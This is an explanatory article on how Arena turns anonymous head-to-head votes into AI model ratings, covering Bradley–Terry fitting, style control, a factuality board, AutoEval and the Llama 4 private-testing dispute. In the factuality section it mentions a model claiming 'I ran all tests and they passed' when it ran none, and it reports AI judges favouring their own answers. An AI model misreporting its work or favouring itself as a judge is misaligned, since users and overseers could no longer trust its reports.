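# Arena ratings of AI models, and how they differ from coding and tool-use performance

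## How votes on two anonymous answers become a rating

Arena (arena.ai) is a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the answer they prefer. The company behind the site turns the votes into a score for each model and publishes the scores as a leaderboard. People often call the score "Arena Elo", after the chess rating system. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the platform's methods, describes Arena as one of the most referenced leaderboards in the field.

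The site opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), LMSYS grew out of a collaboration between UC Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI. The project later became a company, first called LMArena and then Arena.

The competitors are language models, programs that take in text and write text in reply. In a chat they do only this, but with suitable software around it, the same model can also carry out tasks. It writes tool calls, which are structured requests to run something outside the model, such as a shell command, a search or a booking system. The software runs them and returns the results. A language model that works in a loop like this, acting and reading the result until it stops, is called an agent. The software around it is called the harness, or scaffold, and it supplies the model's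 instructions, tools and memory and controls when the model stops.

Arena's best-known leaderboard, the Text Arena, involves very little of this. It ranks models on chat answers, and the evidence is a person's choice between two of them. (Agents have a board of their own, which Arena computes from signals in working sessions and not from such votes.)

### One battle, from prompt to vote

In an Arena battle, a visitor selects "Chat" and types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The names appear only after the visitor votes. Until the vote, any follow-up prompts go to the same two models; after it, the site picks a new pair for the next reply, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains. Votes count towards the leaderboard only if the visitor cast them while the names were hidden. Arena also has a "Side by Side"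 mode, in which visitors choose the two models themselves, but it excludes those votes from the rankings, according to its *FAQ*.

Arena asks users to compare two answers, which they can do without a grading rubric, instead of giving each a mark out of ten. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that a site with many thousands of users cannot hold them all to one rubric. The interface they described in 2024 had four buttons: one for each answer, one for a tie, and one for "both are bad".

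Arena's users write all the prompts, on any subject they like. The data up to January 2024 cover about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. The average prompt was 95 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the average answer was 269. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single exchange of a few hundred words. English accounted for 77% of the conversations.

### The first method: online Elo

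Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, the launch announcement of 3 May 2023, ranked nine models on 4,700 votes. They borrowed the Elo system from chess. Each model has a rating $R$, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one beats the other:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A model with a 400-point lead has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance. In that first table, Vicuna-13B had the highest rating, 1169, and a model from Stability AI had the lowest, 858, so by the formula, Vicuna should win about 86% of their battles.

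After each battle, the system compares the result $S_A$ (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) with the expected score $E_A$ and moves the rating by a fraction of the surprise:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

The loser drops by as much as the winner gains. The constant $K$ sets how far one result can move a rating.

The ratings from this "online" procedure depend on the order of the battles, which is awkward when the models being compared don't change. Suppose models A and B both start at 1000, with $K$ at 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, it goes to 1016 and B to 984. B's expected score is now 45%, so its win in the second battle adds 17.5 points, more than the 16 it lost. B finishes at 1001.5 and A at 998.5. If B wins first instead, A finishes ahead, even though each model still has one win.

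This suits chess, where players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more, and a federation can update ratings after each game without recalculating everyone's history. On Arena it was a nuisance. The December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update from LMSYS reported considerable variability in ratings from the classic Elo algorithm. A larger $K$ let new models climb faster but made the ratings less stable. As a stopgap, LMSYS shuffled the battles into 1,000 random orders, ran Elo on each, and combined the results. This steadied the scores, but the error margins LMSYS took from the same shuffles were too wide.

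### The Bradley–Terry fit

LMSYS dropped online Elo in that same update, on two grounds. It held the complete record of every battle, so it had no need for a method that works one game at a time. And most of its models were static. A chess player has good and bad years, but a file of model weights does not change between Monday and Friday. (Commercial models behind a web service can change without notice, which is why LMSYS began to list dated versions separately.)

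The replacement was the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance that one competitor beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. The win-probability formula is the same as Elo's. What differs is the way the ratings come out of the data: Bradley–Terry looks at all the battles at once and finds the single set of ratings that makes the observed results most likely. Anyone familiar with statistics will recognise this as a logistic regression. Each battle is a row, with +1 in the column of model A, −1 in the column of model B and 0 everywhere else. The outcome $y$ is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. If $p_t$ is the chance that the ratings give A in battle $t$, the fit chooses the ratings that minimise

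$$-\sum_t \big[\, y_t \log p_t + (1 - y_t)\log(1 - p_t) \,\big]$$

If the ratings implied a 95% chance of winning for the eventual loser, the vote adds a large penalty to this sum, and if they implied 55%, it adds a small one. The sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the order problem disappears. The method also has no $K$. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of several ranking methods, in which Elo rankings depended heavily on how the user configured the system. Bradley–Terry has nothing to configure, and the researchers thought it might be the best choice for large datasets with an even number of comparisons for each AI. Arena's dataset is large, but the number of comparisons varies widely between models.

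The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating would change no prediction. By convention, Arena multiplies the raw coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, which puts them in the familiar range of chess ratings. It calls this step purely cosmetic. A 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds only if the raw coefficients are in base-ten units. Arena kept the old name along with the old scale, and the results table in the update that dropped Elo still had a column headed "Arena Elo Rating".

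A tie counts as half a win and half a loss for each side. Here is how that works for three imaginary models that have met 100 times in each pairing:

| Pair | First model wins | Ties | Second model wins | After splitting ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60–40 |
| B against C | 55 | 10 | 35 | 60–40 |
| A against C | 52 | 16 | 32 | 60–40 |

A has 120 wins in total, B has 100 and C has 80. If all three start at 1000, the formula predicts that each model will win 50 votes in each of its two pairings, or 100 in total. A did better than that and C did worse, so A's rating should rise and C's should fall. The ratings fit best when each model's predicted total matches its actual total, which here happens with A at 1047, B at 1000 and C at 953.

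The ratings match the totals but not the individual pairings. They imply that A beats B 56.7% of the time, B beats C 56.7%, and A beats C 63.3%, while the true figure is 60% in all three. No set of ratings could reproduce this table. If A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C at 1.5 to 1, the model multiplies the odds, so A must beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69%. When real votes do not fit a single scale, the ratings can only approximate the results of the individual pairings.

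Reading the result is a matter of running the formula on the gap:

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 7 points | 51% |
| 25 points | 54% |
| 107 points | 65% |
| 400 points | 91% |

The gap between two models' ratings gives the chance that one model's answer wins a vote against the other's. With a 107-point gap, which looks large on a leaderboard, the weaker model still wins about one battle in three. The ratings don't measure whether either answer was good, because two excellent models have the same expected win rates as two poor ones with the same gap between them.

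### Error margins and the rank spread

Arena prints a margin beside each score, such as ±5. This is a 95% confidence interval, which reflects how a different batch of votes from the same crowd would have given a slightly different score. LMSYS first computed it by the bootstrap, which draws a new set of battles at random from the old set, allowing repeats, refits the ratings, and measures how much they vary over many such draws. Chiang and colleagues compared the bootstrap with sandwich standard errors, which come from a formula that remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry curve is only approximately right. They chose the sandwich formula because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. In simulations with known true strengths, the intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. Arena's current code, which the company published as the package Arena-Rank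 when it was still called LMArena, also computes the intervals from a formula instead of resampling.

Readers can check these margins with a rough calculation. Near an even match, one rating point corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of win rate. A win rate measured over 4,273 votes has a margin of about 1.5 percentage points, or roughly ten rating points. This matches the ±10 that Arena showed in mid-November 2026 for the first-place model, a Google entry with that many votes. Halving the margin takes about four times as many votes, and the runner-up, with 20,779 votes, had a margin of ±5.

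Since the margins overlap so much near the top, a plain ranking would suggest more than the data can support. Arena now reports two things. The raw rank is just the position by score, with no ties. The rank spread is the range of positions a model could plausibly hold:

- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower end lies above this model's upper end;
- worst rank = 1 + the number of models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end.

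The mid-November leader was rated 1526±10, a range of 1516 to 1536. Its best possible rank was 1 because no other model's range started above 1536. Its worst was 3 because two other models' ranges ended above 1516. The runner-up, at 1522±5, reached 1527, and a Meta model, at 1511±6, reached 1517. The board therefore showed a rank spread of 1 to 3. Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap.

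Further down the list, the rank spreads widen quickly. The model in 24th place, with just under 4,000 votes, had a spread of 9 to 50. Even a model with many votes can have a wide spread, because the scores are so close together. The 21st model had 132,181 votes and a margin of only ±3, but its spread still ran from 13 to 31.

The 2024 paper had used only the best rank in this range as a model's official rank, so several models could share first place. That rule protected models from being ranked too low by chance, but not from being ranked too high.

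### Which models meet, and which votes count

At launch, the organisers paired models they expected to be closely matched, then switched to drawing pairs uniformly. Chiang and colleagues later designed an "active" rule, which favours the pair whose next vote would most reduce the uncertainty. In a simulation using ratings fitted to 213,576 past votes, the rule needed 4,400 samples instead of 6,800 to estimate the pairwise win rates to a given precision. Estimating the scores themselves took only slightly fewer samples, 16,400 instead of 17,200.

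Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every public model typically has the same chance of selection, subject to adjustments "for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". At least one model in every battle must be publicly available, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, gave more frequent sampling of new and leading models as an example of those adjustments, but the current version omits it.

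Without a correction, uneven sampling would distort the scores. In the three-model example, if A and C had met 1,000 times and the other pairs 100 times each, the fitted ratings would match the A–C result more closely than the other two. This happens because votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If they did, every pairing would imply the same ratings. Weighting each battle by one over the probability of drawing that pair corrects the imbalance, so a pair drawn twice as often counts half as much per battle. Arena states in its policy that this reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities. That is true for bias from the choice of pairs, but reweighting can't correct for who votes or what they ask.

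A public model joins the leaderboard once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. By the arithmetic above, 1,000 votes give a margin of about ±22 points, more than enough to move a strong model ten or twenty places. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), since 30 July 2026 Arena has also offered provisional "AutoEval" scores while a model waits, using models trained on past users' preferences.

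Arena excludes some votes before calculating the ratings. If an answer reveals who made the model ("as a model trained by OpenAI..."), the battle is no longer blind, so from early on the organisers used keywords to remove conversations that named a model or a company. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists several later filters. In September 2025, Arena began to discard votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns and to remove text prompts that asked for an image. In October, it removed the rare battles in which both answers came from the same model through different endpoints. In January 2026, it overhauled its filtering to apply the checks for identity leaks and data quality more consistently across all votes, and the rankings barely changed.

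Chiang and colleagues had tried such a filter for careless voters. It compares each of a user's votes with past votes on the same pair of models, and flags the user if the disagreements add up to more than chance would explain. They tested it on 25 people who entered obvious junk, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary users. With the stricter of two thresholds, it flagged 13 of the junk voters and one ordinary user. They judged this effective, though it missed almost half of the junk voters.

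To check ordinary visitors' votes against expert judgment, graduate students at Berkeley re-judged 160 battles blind, taking three to five minutes over each and looking up facts. The students agreed with the visitors in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79% to 90%. The paper attributes most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

Mistakes of this kind need not favour any particular developer, but they do narrow the gaps between ratings, since a voter who picks at random pulls every win rate towards 50%. Against the weak model Llama-2-13b, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the crowd's votes and 87% and 89% of the two experts'. On the 400-point scale, those win rates correspond to gaps of about 254 points for the crowd and about 329 and 370 for the experts. The crowd's smaller gap is what one would expect, but the sample is small, so the exact numbers deserve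 little weight.

### Battles inside ordinary chats

Until 12 May 2026, the votes behind the Text Arena came from people who had chosen to judge a battle. In March, Arena began an experiment that turned 10% of its direct chats, where a visitor talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. On 12 May it started counting new votes from these battles, and it planned to add the votes from March to May over the following month.

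The change brought in more votes, which narrowed the margins of error. It also shifted the mix of prompts. These battles appear in the middle of a conversation, and according to Arena they lean towards longer queries, harder prompts, coding and instruction following. Visitors must pick one of the two answers or skip the vote, and Arena drops the battle if they skip.

Arena found two biases in the new data. Voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same organisation as the model they had been talking to, so that, say, an Anthropic model had an advantage when it stepped into a conversation that another Anthropic model had begun. Arena corrected for both by giving the regression two more columns. In outline, the fitted equation becomes

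$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{R_A - R_B}{400} + b_1 d + b_2 s$$

where $p$ is the chance that A, on the left, wins; $d$ marks a battle that arose in a direct chat; and $s$ marks whether one of the models shares an organisation with the earlier turns. The fit estimates $b_1$ and $b_2$ together with the ratings. This is possible because the same model turns up on both sides of the screen and in many different conversations, which lets the regression separate the advantage of the seat from the strength of whoever sits in it. The coefficients then soak up the bias and the ratings are, ideally, free of it. Style control, Arena's adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, uses the same device.

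The correction covers only the effects someone thought to include, and it assumes that each effect is the same size for every model. If voters were much more loyal to one company's chatbot than to another's, a single $b_2$ would correct too little for the first and too much for the second.

### What has to hold for the score to mean something

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single strength, which is a fair approximation for chess but doubtful for language models. In the original paper, Chiang and colleagues sorted visitors' prompts by topic and compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on requests to program a game in Python, but only 53.3% on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to rating gaps of about 585 and 23 points. Thirty prompts per topic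 is a small sample, and a GPT-4 judge may favour GPT-4, but neither caveat comes close to explaining a difference of that size. A single overall score combines both topics, so it depends on how many visitors ask about each.

Ratings depend on who votes and what prompts they write, so both must stay roughly stable if scores from different periods are to share one scale. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and warned that chat prompts might not reflect use in production or in specialised fields. In December 2023, LMSYS separated two dated versions of GPT-4. The March version scored 1201, and the June version, which had replaced it, scored 1152. Voters might have preferred the older version, or the mix of voters might have changed over the summer. The two versions had also been compared with different models, since the March version was withdrawn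 before many newer ones arrived. LMSYS put the March version back online to find out, and after 1,000 new votes its win rates were holding up, which is some evidence that voters did prefer it.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes a much larger dataset of 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters' verdicts on the same pair still changed, which suggests that their standards changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month on the same pair. Among the fourteen pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. Individual voters grew harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The effect remained after controlling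 for the prompts' language, content and difficulty.

Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Visitors became harder to please, but they kept preferring the same models. That is fairly good news for the leaderboard, because the Bradley–Terry fit uses preferences. If the site had asked for marks out of ten, older models' scores would have fallen even though the models hadn't changed. However, the data stop in August 2024, well before battles from direct chats changed the mix of prompts, and stable preferences within a pair do not guarantee a stable scale across three years. Arena retires older models from battles, so their scores rest on old votes, and only a chain of shared opponents links a model from 2023 to one from 2026.

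Finally, the entries have to be an unbiased selection. Every score contains some luck, so a developer who tests several unreleased versions and publishes the one that did best will tend to publish one whose score was lucky. *The Leaderboard Illusion* focuses on this practice. The error margin on the published score doesn't account for the versions that stayed private.

### The board in November 2026

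The first table, in May 2023, was based on 4,700 votes. In 2024 the total was over 1.5 million, for more than 100 models, according to a conference poster by Chiang and colleagues. On 22 November 2026 the Text Arena listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, by Arena's published count. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1527, seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and 25 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in eighth place. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1493, and the leader could expect to win about 55% of the votes against it.

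## Style, length and factual accuracy in the votes

Arena visitors can quickly see which of two answers is longer, better laid out or friendlier. Checking which one is true takes more work, and when the Berkeley students reviewed past votes, they found that visitors sometimes missed factual errors.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) generated answers with deliberate flaws and asked crowd workers, experts and AI models to compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. If Arena's visitors judge the same way, a model can gain votes by writing more, even if the extra text is wrong.

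### Adding style to the regression

In August 2024 the Arena team tried to estimate how much of each rating came from presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) starts from two puzzles: why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked below their reputation. The team's answer was style control, which adds four columns to the Bradley–Terry regression. They hold the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists:

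$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

Here $p$ is the chance that A wins, the $\beta$s are the models' strengths, each $z$ is a difference in style, and each $\gamma$ is the weight voters give to it. For length, $z$ starts as the difference in tokens divided by the total for both answers. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalised the features to make their coefficients comparable.

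A model's answers vary in length from battle to battle, so the statistical fit can attribute some of its wins to length. A model that usually writes long answers therefore gets a lower rating than its win record alone would give it.

LMSYS fitted the regression in three ways:

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
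| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit of $z$ is one standard deviation, the length coefficient of 0.249 means that making an answer one standard deviation longer multiplies its odds of winning by about 1.28. Between two equally strong models, the longer answer would then win 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a 43-point rating lead. A one-standard-deviation increase in lists is equivalent to a lead of about five points.

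When length is left out, as in the second row, the coefficient for lists more than triples. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the regression attributes some of the effect of length to lists. Any unmeasured feature can distort these coefficients in the same way.

### Which models moved

The adjustment left OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o in first place but rearranged much of the field below it:

| Model | Overall: no control | Length only | Formatting only | All four | Hard prompts: no control | All four |
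|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but both fell well below it. So GPT-4o mini's writing style explains at least part of the puzzle about its ranking. LMSYS also listed Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, although its own table ranks that model sixth overall both before and after.

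Length had by far the largest coefficient, but correcting for formatting mattered more for Claude 3 Opus. How far a model moves depends on how much voters care about a feature and how much the model differs from its opponents on it. A feature with a modest effect can still move a model a long way if the model differs greatly from its opponents on it, especially where scores are close together.

*Sentiment Control* later extended Arena's method to tone and emojis. Arena counted the emojis and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone of the answers in each conversation, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. The 64% is a raw win rate, so it may partly reflect stronger models having a more positive tone. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of battles, which Arena suspects is due to requests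 such as "Roast me". When tone and emojis were added to the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

### The boards with and without the adjustment

Style control is now part of the default Text Arena score, and visitors can switch it off. On 27 October 2026, Arena's uncorrected board had Gemini 4 Argon first, with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 behind it (prices and vote counts identify the models). The table compares five leading models with their default scores on Arena's board of 22 November:

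| Model | Without style control, 27 October | With style control, 22 November | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1526 ± 7 | 1520 | −6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1516 ± 7 | 1507 | −9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1513 ± 6 | 1502 | −11 |
| Muse Wonder | 1501 ± 8 | 1512 | +11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1491 ± 4 | 1504 | +13 |

The two boards are nearly four weeks of voting apart, so style control is not the only cause of the differences between them. But new votes alone can't easily explain the change in the gap between the two Fable models. Fable 5.1 leads its predecessor by 22 points without style control and trails it by two points with it. Much of the newer model's gain with voters probably came from longer or more heavily formatted answers. Meta's Muse Wonder rises with style control and overtakes Opus 5.5.

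These are small changes in win rate, since a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes. But the top fifteen models on the November board are within 34 points of each other, so a shift of ten points can move a model several places.

Without style control, GPT-4o mini ranks 265th, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 291st. On the default board, which applies style control, Claude 3 Opus is ahead, at 268th to GPT-4o mini's 277th. Style control had the same effect on these two models in 2024.

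### What the adjustment leaves in, and what it takes out

Like Arena's other corrections, style control adjusts only for the features it measures. The four original features would not capture flattery, a confident tone or a habit of ending with an eager question. Style control also applies a single length preference to all voters and subjects, although someone who asks for a capital city probably wants less text than someone who asks for a business plan.

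The regression can also correct too much, and that error is harder to fix. A longer answer may win because it contains more of what the user needed, and the regression then discounts that useful content as if it were style. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through its steps is both longer and more likely to be right. The LMSYS analysis was observational, and nobody had shown voters the same content at two lengths. LMSYS said it wanted to run randomised trials to measure the effects properly.

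The corrected rating estimates how models would rank if their answers matched on a few visible features. It does not measure substance, since a model could still win votes with a false answer of average length.

### Checking the claims themselves

On 14 July 2026 Arena launched a factuality leaderboard, which is based on checking answers directly for errors. *Factuality in the Arena* describes the procedure. Arena draws battles at random, breaks each answer into individual claims, and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. For example, it would keep "The current US president is 82 years old" but not an opinion on the president's performance. Several AI search agents then check each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena calibrates these estimates against claims with verified labels.

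The average probability for each answer decides a second, factual contest between the same two models. If $\bar q_A$ and $\bar q_B$ are the averages, the result for A is

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar q_A - \bar q_B)/\tau}}$$

so a small difference in accuracy gives a result near one half, close to a tie, and a large one gives something near a clear win. Arena sets the constant $\tau$ so that these results vary about as much as human votes do.

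An answer with no checkable claims cannot lose the factual comparison. Arena records a tie if the opponent's claims are true overall, and a loss for the opponent if they are false overall. If neither answer has a checkable claim, the battle counts only as a human vote.

One Bradley–Terry fit then combines the two kinds of result. It looks for the single set of ratings that minimises

$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

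plus a small penalty on extreme ratings. Each $L$ measures how badly the ratings predict one kind of result, and $w$ is the weight on factuality, 25% by default. At zero the board would rank preference alone, and at 100% accuracy alone.

Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains why the weight on factuality isn't higher than 25%. The checking is pedantic, and a model could get a perfect score by making no claims at all. Because the method uses an average, an answer with two true claims also scores higher than one with nine true claims and one false one, though many readers would find the second more useful. The votes are meant to offset these problems. Arena expects the 25% weight to keep inaccurate models from the top, but visitors still have to select the board under "Corrections".

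For the launch, Arena labelled over two million claims. About 1.3 million came from 130,000 Text Arena battles, and the rest came from its board for models with web search. Text Arena answers contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true by a strict standard, or roughly two false claims for every three answers. Models were most accurate on mathematics and least accurate on legal and government questions.

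Voter preference and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation, and Arena calls them "largely orthogonal". Most of the models voters liked best lost points as factuality counted for more. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, while OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 dropped heavily. OpenAI was the only company whose flagship models had become steadily more accurate. Arena found OpenAI's newest models generally more factual than Anthropic's, although voters generally preferred Anthropic's.

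OpenAI's highest-ranked model was 30th, with 1472 points, on Arena's uncorrected ranking of late October. The July labels show that a low place in the votes is poor evidence of inaccuracy. They don't cover models released since then, so they can't be used to judge how accurate the current leaders are.

The factuality score is also narrow, covering only statements about the world that a search can confirm. It does not cover a model's statements about its own work. Arena gives the example of a model that reports "I ran all tests and they passed" when it ran none. For someone choosing a model to change code, false reports like this may do more harm than factual errors about the world.

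### AI judges in place of voters

While a new model waits for votes, Arena shows provisional AutoEval scores. These come from a reward model, which Arena trained on millions of past votes to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model reads a prompt and one answer and assigns the answer a number. The difference between two answers' numbers determines the predicted probability that a voter would choose the first.

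To score a new model, Arena has it answer prompts from live battles. The reward model compares each new answer with an existing answer to the same prompt. Arena adds these simulated votes to the human votes for all the other models and computes the score by its usual method.

Arena tested AutoEval by using a reward model trained on data up to the end of April 2026 to score models released later. AutoEval's ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. In head-to-head comparisons across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded ten points, and every time when it exceeded fifteen.

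That agreement is close enough to place a new model in roughly the right part of the table. It is less useful near the top, where only 14 points separated fifth place from fifteenth on 22 November. A high correlation is also easier to reach when the field includes both strong and weak models. Because the reward model learns from votes, it also learns the voters' preference for length and polish. Close agreement with the human board is therefore not evidence that either ranking reflects factual accuracy.

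Many other evaluations ask a general-purpose chatbot which answer is better. Arena reports that its reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than such judges, including GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models. Presentation also affects chatbot judges' choices. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o changed its choice in 39.4% of cases after they recast answers as comprehensive lists. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer judges may change their choices less often.

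An AI judge may also have to evaluate its own responses. In *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published on 30 September 2026, Arena found that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans choose them. This is a relative increase, so if people chose a model's responses in 40% of comparisons, that model would choose them in 68% when acting as a judge with this bias.

Comparing AI judges with people matters because a strong model that often picks its own answer may be right. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) also used human ratings as the baseline in *Play Favorites*, with more than 5,000 prompts and answers and nine AI judges. They found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of related models. But people also miss errors, so some of the gap between judges and voters could come from judges correctly choosing an answer the voters undervalued.

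Questions with known answers avoid that difficulty. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and code, and found that much of the self-preference of stronger models was justified because their answers were better. When those models were wrong, however, they were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own incorrect answers.

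Puig-Hall and Oozeer (2026) suspected that even this might not be favouritism, because a judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They compared how often judges wrongly chose their own answers with how often the judges wrongly chose another model's. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. The bias seems real but smaller than it appears from raw counts. Arena's 70% is best read as a gap between judges and voters, and favouritism may explain only part of it.

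AutoEval's reward model doesn't write answers, so it can't favour its own. It could still be biased towards a family of models if Arena built it from a model in that family.

### The case for counting preference

Style control removes credit for some useful qualities. Headings help readers find things in a long answer, and a friendly tone may be what someone wants from a chat. Arena itself says, "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do." Its labels support this view, since neither answer contained a checkable claim in 24% of the audited Text Arena battles. For a poem or a difficult message to a friend, the user's preference may be the best evidence of quality.

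The objection is stronger for questions with right and wrong answers, where the choice of prompts can help. If a question is easy, both models get it right and voters choose based on presentation. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties were over a third more common on very easy questions, and suggested that a tie is often better evidence about the question than about the models.

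Arena's hard-prompt category grew out of a 2024 project to find prompts that distinguish between models. LMSYS (2024) sorted 200,000 user queries into more than 4,000 topics and had AI models grade the prompts on criteria such as specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving. The resulting test set, Arena-Hard, clearly separated 87.4% of model pairs, compared with 22.6% for the team's older benchmark, MT-Bench. An AI judge scored both tests, so the result doesn't show that human voters judge models more accurately on these prompts.

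In late 2025 Arena introduced Arena Expert, a category for expert-level prompts, which it recommends for telling frontier models apart. People who write such prompts are more likely to be able to judge the answers. Style still matters on harder questions, though. In the 2024 analysis, Grok-2 mini ranked fifth on hard prompts before the correction for style and thirteenth after it.

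## Llama 4 and the dispute over private testing

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone can download, and announced an Arena score of 1417. The score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also tied for first in Arena's coding category. With style control, it came fifth.

That score belonged to an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation, as Meta disclosed in the fine print of its announcement. The model Meta had released was a different one. People who compared the two found that the Arena version wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, while the downloadable version wrote much plainer ones.

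Arena responded within days in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. It said that Meta had not followed Arena's policy in the way it expected of developers, and should have been clearer that the entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version tuned to appeal to human voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review, promised to update its policies, and added the downloadable version to the site. A few days later that version entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, below GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024.

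The downloadable Maverick also did poorly on coding. Aider, an open-source programming assistant, has a benchmark of 225 difficult exercises in six programming languages. Maverick solved 15.6% of them, while DeepSeek's V3 model of March 2025, also free to download, solved 55%. The Maverick that tied for first on Arena's coding prompts was a different model, so these results don't show how much Arena votes and coding tests differ for a single model. But a programmer who chose Maverick for its Arena rank would have downloaded the one that scored 15.6%.

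By 22 November 2026 the released Maverick had dropped to 260th of 427 models on the Text Arena, eight places above Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024.

### What the study of private testing counted

At the end of April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had tested 27 unnamed models on Arena before launching Llama 4. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked for Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models on Arena. Cohere had noticed that its models seemed to appear less often than those of larger rivals. When it asked Arena about this in November 2024, it learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model at once.

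In private testing, a developer gives Arena one or more unreleased versions of a model. Arena enters them in battles under codenames and shows the developer their scores. The developer can then choose which version to release, or withdraw them all. Arena publishes scores only for models that the public can use, so the scores of unreleased versions stay private.

The researchers combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The records left out private entries because Arena removes those battles before it releases data. To find the private entries, the researchers used a script to ask models who they were in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, and then vote for a tie. Arena discards such battles, so the script should not have affected the ratings.

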